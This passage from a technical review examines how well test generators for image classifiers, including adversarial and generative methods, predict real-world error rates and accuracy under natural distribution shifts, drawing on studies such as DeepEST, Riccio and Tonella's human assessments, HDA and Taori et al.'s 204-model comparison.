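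Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. After adversarial training, its average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. They concluded from their estimates that such training can harm reliability when it reduces ordinary accuracy too much. They judged the training beneficial for a simulated underwater vehicle, where precision fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

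They also tested the method on CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. CORONET uses only 11 inputs, so scaling is less of a problem, and the estimate agreed with a simulation using 100,000 random samples. This is good evidence that the calculation works in a small input space, but it doesn't show that the estimated error rate would match the rate in hospitals.

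### Sampling directly from use

A tester can avoid cells, r-separation and assumptions about the boundary by drawing random inputs from real use and checking the model's answers. If the error rate is $\lambda$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-\lambda)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\lambda$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-\lambda)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

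The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 2,000 inputs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that λ is below 0.0015. The model in the two-cell example has almost exactly that error rate, so it would pass 2,000 such tests in a row one time in 20.

This bound holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary, but someone has to label every sampled input correctly. The inputs must also be independent, which successive video frames are not, and the operational profile must stay the same after the test.

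*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) makes the same two assumptions for classifiers in autonomous vehicles, but adds evidence from before the system went into operation. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that this evidence justifies. The method then reports the probability distribution least favourable to the system among all those consistent with these beliefs. Robustness tests could supply some of the earlier evidence, though the assessor would still have to justify what they imply about λ.

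Small random samples often contain no failures. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) repeatedly sampled inputs to a digit classifier with a true error rate of 0.95%. With a small sample, 18 of 30 repetitions found no failures and so gave an estimated accuracy of 100%, about as many as would be expected by chance with samples of 50. The 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, which is correct but not very informative, and the developers would have had no failures to learn from.

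### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues built DeepEST to find more failures while still estimating the error rate in use reliably. It starts with a large collection of unlabelled inputs from use and chooses which ones people should label. It picks the first input at random. After that, it makes 20% of its picks at random and 80% by favouring inputs that look likely to fail, because the model's confidence is low or they are unlike the training data. Picking one such input makes it more likely to pick others.

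The sample now contains too many failures, so the raw failure rate is much too high. DeepEST corrects for this by recording the probability $q$ with which it chose each input and counting each failure as $1/q$ failures. A failing input that had a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 failures. On average, it contributes $\frac{1}{50} \times 50 = 1$, the same as if the tester had labelled every input. The correction works only if every remaining input has some chance of selection, which the random choices ensure.

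Nobody can convert the failure count of a tool such as RobOT into an error rate in the same way, because RobOT's altered images were never among the inputs collected from use and so have no known selection probability to weight them by.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, give the correction for a simpler scheme, in which each of $N$ inputs has a fixed probability $\pi_i$ of selection at every draw and $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

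$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

If a tester applies this method to 100,000 inputs from the two-cell example and draws 200 of them, about half from each cell, the sample will contain about 50 failures from B. A simple random sample of 200 would contain 0.3 failures on average. Each failure from B adds only 0.00001 to the estimate of λ, while a failure from A adds about 0.01, but only about one sample in ten contains a failure from A. The estimate is therefore usually near 0.0005 and occasionally above 0.01. It averages 0.0015, and its standard deviation is 0.0032, compared with 0.0027 for simple random sampling, so the tester finds far more failures but estimates λ slightly less precisely.

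The DeepEST experiments had a similar result. Guerriero and colleagues tested five classifiers with 200 labelled inputs each and repeated every experiment 30 times. The table compares simple random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that uses only the model's confidence and one that combines confidence with distance from the training data. Precision is relative to simple random sampling, so values above 1 are better.

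| Classifier | Failures, random sampling | Failures, confidence only | Precision, confidence only | Failures, combined | Precision, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 24.9 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 108.7 | 0.69 |

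The confidence version found the most failures on every classifier, but its estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. The combined version found fewer failures but was much more precise on three of the five classifiers. The paper's summary reports 5 to 30 times as many failures, which is true of the confidence version on three classifiers, but on CIFAR-100 it found only 2.3 times as many. The inputs "from use" were the standard test sets, so the experiments show that the sampling method works but don't measure any deployed system's error rate. In DeepSample, the same team compared DeepEST with five newer sampling schemes, which did better in almost every setting.

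Robustness tests could help choose which photographs to label in such schemes. A tester could count how often small random changes alter the model's answer on each unlabelled photograph from use, and favour the least stable ones. If the model makes more errors on these, the sample will contain more failures and the estimate may become more precise. If it doesn't, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased, and the tester will learn from the labels that robustness failures were a poor guide to errors in use.

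## Human judgements of whether failing test inputs are realistic

A robustness failure may be a false alarm because the altered image has become unrecognisable or no longer fits the seed image's label. People can check for this by looking at the image, but the check is hard to automate.

Test generators tend to change an image's true label because they search for images that change the classifier's answer, and turning a 5 into a 6 is an effective way to do that. The share of false alarms grows as classifiers improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 altered digits now look like a different digit, and two classifiers both read those 50 as the new digit. A classifier that misreads 5% of the other 950 produces about 98 apparent failures, half of them false alarms. A classifier that misreads only 0.5% produces about 55, and 91% are false alarms. Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier study of theirs that similarly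 found failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the model under test was good.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

In their later study, Riccio and Tonella compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit pixels. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations alter the internal representation from which a generative model generates an image. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define its curves. Every seed image showed either the digit 5 or a pizza. Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier got wrong. All except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet photographs, also produced 20 misclassified images of that kind.

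Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it did not belong to the task. In the table, "valid" is the share of images that both people recognised, excluding those they disagreed on. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the seed's 5 or pizza.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | Label kept | SVHN: valid | Label kept | ImageNet: valid | Label kept |
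|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

SINVAD generated convincing images of house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. For the rest, a prediction other than "5" is not enough to show that the classifier is wrong. DeepXplore usually preserved the label on handwritten digits, but some of its images were unrealistic because its lighting effect turned the seeds almost completely black or white.

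Leaving out disagreements inflates the SVHN figures. The two assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers, so people can hardly label those images with confidence. Both assessors recognised only 70 of DLFuzz's 100 house numbers and 52 of DeepXplore's. Some of this confusion may arise because SVHN's original photographs are small and blurry. Riccio and Tonella report no agreement rate for unaltered photographs, so it is hard to separate this effect from that of the test generators' changes. The label-kept rates may also differ for digits other than 5.

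### Automatic validators

Paying people to inspect every test input is expensive, so researchers have built software to check inputs automatically. Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects any image whose reconstruction is worse than a set threshold. DAIV sets the threshold by comparing the training images with an unrelated set, such as images of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the training images' reconstruction errors and sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of such images, which was 0.01% in this study.

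Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time and call this a good match, but their counts suggest otherwise. People accepted about nine in ten images, so a validator that accepted everything would have scored about 88% by the same averaging. SelfOracle accepted all 65 images that people rejected from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations. Among DeepXplore's handwritten digits, SelfOracle rejected 60 readable ones and accepted all 18 unreadable ones, perhaps because a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct. On ImageNet, neither validator rejected anything.

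### Newer generative models

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, which Riccio co-wrote, compares three kinds of generative model under the same search procedure. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) compress and reconstruct images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Diffusion models start with noise and remove it step by step. The researchers gave each model 100 seeds per task and changed its internal representation of the image until the classifier's prediction changed. They recruited 364 assessors and again had two assess each image.

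The table shows how many of the apparent failures both assessors accepted as valid images with the seed's label. The results are for the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
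| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 apparent failures, or 33%. The true share could be higher, because the other two thirds include images on which the assessors disagreed. Diffusion models did much better on colour photographs of objects than on digits. (The paper's text credits them with up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its results table gives 37 against 5.)

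Smaller starting steps barely raised the share of confirmed failures, to 271 of 715 (38%). The researchers found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid. But the search doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so a run that starts with small steps may later take larger ones.

### Measuring naturalness without people

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, used LPIPS instead of human assessors. LPIPS compares two images using features extracted by a neural network, and a low score means the altered image looks similar to its seed. They tested DeepHunter, SINVAD, DeepFault (which targets neurons associated with past errors) and AdvGAN (which trains a network to produce adversarial changes). The table shows the share of seeds for which each tool found a failure, with LPIPS in brackets.

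| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% (0.45) | 72.0% (0.23) | 34.0% (0.22) |
| DeepFault | 1.0% (0.17) | 90.0% (0.61) | 42.6% (0.44) |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% (0.12) | 83.8% (0.29) | 32.0% (0.30) |
| SINVAD | 89.0% (0.29) | 52.3% (0.56) | 100% (0.94) |

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is not meaningful, because its VAE could not handle large photographs and produced invalid images, some of them plain black. A ranking by failures alone would have put it first. Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which find more failures tend to make less natural images. This broadly fits the ImageNet results but not the MNIST results, where AdvGAN found the most failures and also had the best LPIPS score.

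LPIPS measures similarity to the seed, which is only a rough substitute for realism. A photograph of the same panda from another angle would score badly, while a 5 whose lower curve closes to form a 6 might score well.

### Distribution-aware generation

Some researchers have tried to build realism into the search for failing inputs. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* that most tools waste effort on failures that users would rarely encounter. Their method, HDA, chooses seeds that resemble common inputs and then looks for hard-to-notice changes to them.

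1. Compress the training images to between 4 and 32 numbers each and estimate their density, as in the cell-based reliability model. A high density means that similar images are common.
2. Multiply each candidate seed's density by a measure of its fragility, and keep the seeds with the highest products. A seed counts as fragile if the model's output for it is close to its output for some image of another class, which a tester can calculate without attacking the model.
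3. Create many altered versions of each seed, and repeatedly select, combine and mutate the best ones. No pixel value may change by more than $r$, a limit based on the distance between classes.

At first, step 3 tries only to make the model fail. It maximises the margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one. Once most of the altered versions fail, it also penalises visible changes, and maximises

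$$\mathrm{margin}(x') - a\cdot\mathrm{MSE}(x', x_0)$$

Here $a$ is a weight, and MSE is the mean squared difference in pixel values between the seed $x_0$ and the altered image $x'$. If most versions stop failing, the search goes back to using only the margin.

HDA's seeds came from regions 3.5 to 12 times as dense as randomly chosen seeds did. DeepGini's seeds came from sparser regions than random ones, which suggests that the inputs a model is least sure about are often unusual. HDA also made only small changes to its seeds. On MNIST, its failing inputs were an average of 0.076 from their seeds, compared with 0.558 for a method that samples directly from a generative model. That method had turned at least one 7 into what looked like a 1.

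Huang and colleagues then retrained models on failing inputs from several methods. These are the results with 5,000 inputs.

| Source of inputs | MNIST robustness | MNIST test accuracy | SVHN robustness | SVHN test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0% | 98.73% | 0% | 94.86% |
| PGD | 84.09% | 97.05% | 72.88% | 81.43% |
| Neuron coverage | 48.91% | 98.77% | 38.59% | 85.66% |
| Generative sampling | 47.26% | 97.43% | 20.56% | 82.32% |
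| HDA | 96.71% | 98.42% | 86.88% | 88.67% |

HDA had the highest robustness on both datasets, but the scoring favoured it. Huang and colleagues created the scoring examples around the same 10,000 seeds that supplied the retraining inputs, and selected examples with the kind of naturalness that HDA searches for. The examples also targeted the original models, which is why those models scored zero.

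The accuracy figures are more worrying for Claim 4, that retraining on failures lowers the error rate in use. Retraining on HDA's inputs raised the error rate on ordinary house numbers from 5.1% to 11.3%. With 50,000 inputs, robustness rose to 91.26%, but the error rate on ordinary house numbers rose to 19.4%. Huang and colleagues assume that inputs in use will resemble the training data. If so, the ordinary test set is a good sample of real use, and retraining on these carefully chosen failures made the model much worse at its task.

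No human assessors judged HDA's images, and its measure of naturalness actually measures how small the change to an image is. The change to the panda image shifts every value by 0.007, which gives an MSE of about 0.00005. Darkening a photograph uniformly by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01, about 200 times as high. HDA would therefore rate the panda image as more natural, even though photographs often darken this way at dusk and no camera produces the pattern added to the panda.

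### The decision-stability reply

Two testing papers from 2026 avoid the question of labels by defining a failure as a change from the classifier's answer on the original image. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that takes a seed image, such as a 3, and an "anchor" from another class, such as an 8. It compresses both, moves the compressed seed three tenths of the way towards the anchor, and turns the result back into an image. Duan and colleagues say that the failures violate decision stability and show that the model is too sensitive, but need not be "definitive semantic errors". *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, which alters the parts of an image that most influence the classifier's decision.

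Reporting changed answers as instability is more accurate than calling them all mistakes, and it requires no labelling. Stability can also matter in itself, for example to someone who photographs the same object twice and gets two answers. But instability doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error. Two different answers guarantee that at least one is wrong only if both images have the same correct label, which this approach doesn't assume.

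LATTE illustrates the difficulty. Any classifier that reads both the 3 and the 8 correctly has to change its answer somewhere between them. That change is a fault if the picture still looks like a 3 when it happens, so someone has to look at the picture to tell.

In the LATTE paper, Duan and colleagues try to show that the generated images stay close to their seeds by comparing features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. On MNIST, the average distance is 0.112 for LATTE and 0.135 for SINVAD. LATTE's lower distance isn't very reassuring, since Riccio and Tonella's assessors found that 42% of SINVAD's valid handwritten digits no longer showed the seed's label. Moving farther towards the anchor produces more failures but also more drift from the seed. Halfway to the anchor, the distance reaches about 0.29 for one digit classifier.

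A count of stability violations therefore cannot stand in for a count of errors, let alone estimate λ. The classifier that labels every image "dog" has perfect decision stability. Developers also need labels again to retrain the network, because each training image must have one. If they copied the seed's label onto a 3 that has become an 8, the network would be trained on a wrong label.

### Counting failures and counting faults

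Even real failures are hard to count usefully. BayesWarp's best variant found about 3,190 failures on one small digit classifier, but none for 53% of the seeds. After finding one failure from a seed, it keeps searching around that seed for more images with the same wrong label, so many of the 3,190 are probably near copies. A larger search budget would raise the count without revealing anything new about the model.

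The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per seed or per generated image. On ImageNet, DeepHunter found a failure for 34% of seeds, but only 2.27% of the images it generated were failures. For LATTE, Duan and colleagues generated 10,000 images from each of 100 seeds and reported 2,982 failures on one digit classifier. The paper does not make clear whether this figure is an average per seed, which would be 30% of the images, or the total, which would be 0.3%.

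Both papers by Duan and colleagues also count the distinct wrong labels. For BayesWarp on CIFAR-10, this reduces more than 4,000 failures to eight or nine kinds, out of a possible nine. The measure is crude, since a classifier might mislabel one house number as an 8 because of blur and another because of a shadow, and blur alone might produce several different wrong labels.

Testers can use clustering to try to group failures by cause. They use a neural network to extract features from each failing image, then group images with similar features. Density-based clustering, a common choice, puts two images in the same group if a chain of close neighbours connects them, so testers do not have to choose the number of groups beforehand. People can then inspect a few images from each group and look for what they share. Riccio and Tonella cite an experiment by Attaoui and colleagues in which people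 identified the common cause as well from five images per group as from 10 to 15.

The number of groups is only an estimate of the number of faults. It depends on which features the tester extracts and how close two images must be to count as neighbours, and images that look alike can fail for different reasons. Retraining on part of a group is a better check. If the group shares one fault, retraining should correct the rest of the group and little else, as it roughly did in the July 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A developer would still need to weight each fault by how often users encounter it.

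### Recognisable images that never occur

Assessors in these studies said what an image showed but did not estimate how often a camera would produce such an image, and they probably could not have done so. Riccio and Tonella separate validity from realism because people may recognise a dog in a digitally altered picture that looks nothing like a real photograph.

DLFuzz did best with assessors overall. People could read its images because the changes were slight, but Riccio and Tonella think such pixel-level corruption would rarely arise outside an attack or a camera malfunction. The altered panda would pass both human checks too. HDA's density estimate does not solve this problem. Its compression discards most fine pixel changes, so an altered image gets nearly the same density as its seed, however unlikely the alteration is.

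Conversely, some invalid images occur in real use. A covered lens produces the same black picture that made SINVAD's ImageNet result useless, and people will photograph cars with an app built to identify animals. A validity filter removes both images from the tests because no animal label would be correct for either, but the deployed system still has to respond to them.

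## Comparisons across many models of robustness scores and accuracy on real data

A developer choosing between two models may not care whether any particular failing image is realistic, as long as the model with the better robustness score also makes fewer mistakes on real photographs. This developer is relying on Claim 3, that test scores rank models correctly for use. To investigate the claim, researchers measure each of many models on a robustness test, such as accuracy on blurred or adversarial images, and on separately collected, unedited photographs. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The Pearson correlation, $r$, is 1 when the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line.

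Researchers create a synthetic shift by editing existing images and a natural shift by collecting unedited images from other places or later times. Natural shifts are closer to real use, but the images still come from datasets that researchers assembled, not from any system's operational profile.

This design compares only each model's overall scores, so it cannot test Claim 1, that the same failures recur in use. Suppose ten models misclassify between 5% and 50% of a set of artificially fogged images, and each model has the same error rate on a set of new photographs as it had on the fogged images. The two error rates would be perfectly correlated even if none of the new photographs showed fog.

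### Accuracy as a confounder

Better models tend to do better on every test, so two tests can correlate without having anything else in common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. Model A is 80% accurate on the standard test set and 75% accurate on a shifted one. Model B is 90% accurate on the first and 76% on the second. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while A loses only 5.

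To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted test set. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. To obtain it, Taori and colleagues take models that nobody had tried to make robust, replace each accuracy $a$ with $\ln(a/(1-a))$, and fit a straight line to the results. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 50% to 68%.

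Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 70% for model A and 81% for model B, but A scores 75% and B scores 76%. A's effective robustness is then 5 points and B's is −5. A developer who expects shifted images should still choose B, because it makes slightly fewer mistakes on them. Effective robustness is instead useful for finding out whether a training method or a test score adds anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

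Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training method produces in a particular model. A method can improve effective robustness and still have negative relative robustness if it lowers accuracy on ordinary images a lot and accuracy on shifted images somewhat less. Relative robustness is more relevant to Claim 4, that retraining on failures lowers the error rate in use.

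### 204 models on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which required about a billion predictions. Of the classifiers, 78 were ordinary models. Most of the others were trained on much more data or used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are a historical baseline.

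The synthetic tests included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, and four PGD attacks of 100 steps each. The attacks were run on each model separately, which avoids the main weakness of the RobOT experiments. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, which repeats the construction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. The natural tests also included frames from two video collections.

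Ordinary accuracy explained practically all of the variance in ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$), 95% on ObjectNet and on one of the two sets of video frames, and 83% on the other set, which left little for a robustness score to explain. Every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but people score about the same on both, so the new photographs are probably not much harder to recognise.

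Among the models that were not ordinary, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with performance on corrupted images and −0.05 with performance under attack. Performance on corrupted images therefore explained only about 6% of the variance in effective robustness.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
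|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.13% | 41.59% | 21.24% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on varied edits of its images | 75.82% | 58.29% | 33.73% | −0.08 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 8 brightness levels | 47.91% | 23.93% | 46.97% | 1.35 points |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.18% | 47.33% | 30.64% | 2.09 points |

Training on edited images raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but effective robustness on new photographs by only 0.7 points. Adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under attack and raised effective robustness by about two points. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 28 points, which makes the model a poor choice for ordinary photographs.

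The last model had the highest effective robustness of the four because it was trained on a larger and more varied set of images. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

The average over all corruptions could hide individual tests that predict well, so Taori and colleagues also checked each one. Accuracy on brightened images had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, one of the highest they found. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28 points, compared with −0.36 for a baseline model. The brightness test may help rank existing models, as in Claim 3, although training a model to pass it barely improves effective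 robustness, contrary to Claim 4.

Even the ranking may not be reliable. With dozens of synthetic tests to choose from, a few will correlate well by chance. The correlation for brightness also fell to 0.34 when the images were brightened in memory instead of loaded from the published, compressed files. Some of the test's predictive value may therefore come from compression, which Ford and colleagues had already found could change a model's accuracy considerably.

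### Neighbouring video frames

The results were quite different for small changes between video frames. Taori and colleagues took one frame and up to 20 of its nearest neighbours, all of which look much the same to a person, and counted the model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. This resembles a robustness test, except that the changes occurred naturally in the video.

The table shows how well synthetic scores predicted effective robustness on each natural test. It comes from a fuller calculation in the same paper, which gives almost the same figures for ImageNetV2 as the earlier one.

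| Natural test | Correlation with corruption score | Correlation with attack score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single frames, first video collection | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single frames, second video collection | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, first collection | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, second collection | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 are high, even after the adjustment for accuracy on single frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first collection and 4.9 on the second. These results are good evidence that resistance to adversarial changes carries over to some small natural changes.

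But most of these models were still less accurate than ordinary ones. Among versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between neighbouring frames, but they were less accurate to begin with, so the ordinary model would usually have been better for a video application.

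Models that did unusually well on synthetic fog or low-contrast tests tended to do worse than expected on neighbouring video frames, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.64. Adversarial training is a likely reason, since it makes models steadier from frame to frame but worse at low contrast. An average over many corruptions therefore mixes tests that favour adversarially trained models with tests that disadvantage them.

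Adversarial training raised absolute accuracy on one natural shift, ImageNet-R, though it does not help on all unedited images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training.

### Why adversarial training might help on one shift and hurt on another

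*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests one reason for the mixed results. It considers classifiers that learn to rely on misleading cues. The usual example is a classifier that has to distinguish water birds from land birds, when most of the water birds in its training data appear in front of water.

In a simple version of their model, the classifier sees two features. The core feature (the bird) always matches the label, and the spurious feature (the background) matches it in most training images. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easily a classifier can read the core feature and the spurious feature, and $\tau$ is the weight it gives to the background relative to the bird. Its accuracy is then

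$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

with a plus sign for images whose background matches the label and a minus sign for the rest. As before, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ both equal 4. A classifier that ignores the background ($\tau = 0$) is 97.7% accurate on all images. One that gives the background half as much weight as the bird ($\tau = 0.5$) is 99.6% accurate when the background matches and 81.4% accurate when it does not. If the background matches in 95% of ordinary test images, the second classifier scores higher on them than the first (98.7% against 97.7%), even though it is less accurate on new data where the background matches only half the time (90.5% against 97.7%).

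Training on adversarially altered data changes how much the classifier relies on each feature. With large alterations, the classifier relied more on whichever was easier to read, the background or the bird. With alterations limited under the $L_\infty$ norm, training also reduced reliance on the background over a wide range of conditions, as long as the background was only moderately correlated with the label. These results come from mathematical analysis and artificial data. If photographs behave similarly, the effect of adversarial training on a new dataset depends on which misleading cues the training images contained, and a robustness score does not show which cues those were.

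### Photographs selected because a model failed on them

The ImageNet-A dataset consists of real photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that, as a result of this selection, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Neither the average corruption score nor the average attack score predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-A, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.12 respectively.

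They give a similar case from language. Swag, a test of common-sense inference, was filtered to be hard for existing models. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%.

This matters for testing tools because they also collect inputs on which one particular model fails. These inputs can be very hard for that model but easy for a slightly different one. A developer who used RobOT to collect the current model's failures and then tested a replacement on them would probably overestimate how much better the replacement was.

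### Real and artificial snow

A 2025 study by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, appears to contradict the 2020 results. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in typical weather. The test images were Cityscapes scenes with 15 artificial corruptions and real street scenes from ACDC, taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over all classes.

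| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones and that photographs of real bad weather are unnecessary.

The two studies measure different things, so they do not really conflict. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on ordinary images. Their models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer models usually do better on every measure. The ImageNet data shows the same pattern before any adjustment. Three ordinary models, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and NASNet-A-Large, are 57%, 76% and 83% accurate on ImageNet and 22%, 42% and 62% accurate on its corrupted images. Since ImageNet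 accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, raw corruption scores would also rank these three correctly by ImageNetV2 accuracy. The weak correlation of 0.24 appears only after removing what ImageNet accuracy already predicts.

A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let $x$ be the score on artificial corruptions, $y$ the score in real bad weather and $z$ the score on ordinary images. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ with $z$ held fixed is

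$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ each had a correlation of 0.87 with ordinary performance, the product $r_{xz}\,r_{yz}$ would be 0.757, and subtracting it from 0.759 would leave almost nothing. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the correlations with ordinary performance, so we can't tell how much would remain. Their result supports the basic form of Claim 3, that the scores rank models roughly correctly, but it does not show that a developer can learn anything from the corruption test that they couldn't learn from the ordinary test set.

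The results for separate weather conditions are harder to explain by general quality alone, because it should have produced high correlations for fog and night as well. Artificial fog may be a poor imitation of real fog. However, the study covers only about 26 combinations of architecture and network, and if these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is not a reliable guide to which real conditions it predicts.

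### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If some artificial corruptions predict performance on natural images better than others, a tester could try to assemble a set that predicts it better. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) began with 40 candidate corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model on images with the first corruption and another on images with the second, then measured how much of the benefit of training on one corruption also came from training on the other.

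For example, suppose training on blur improves a model's performance by 20 points on blurred images and 10 on noisy ones, while training on noise improves it by 40 points on noisy images and 5 on blurred ones. Blur training then provides a quarter of the benefit of noise training on noisy images, and noise training provides a quarter of the benefit of blur training on blurred images. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, 0.25.

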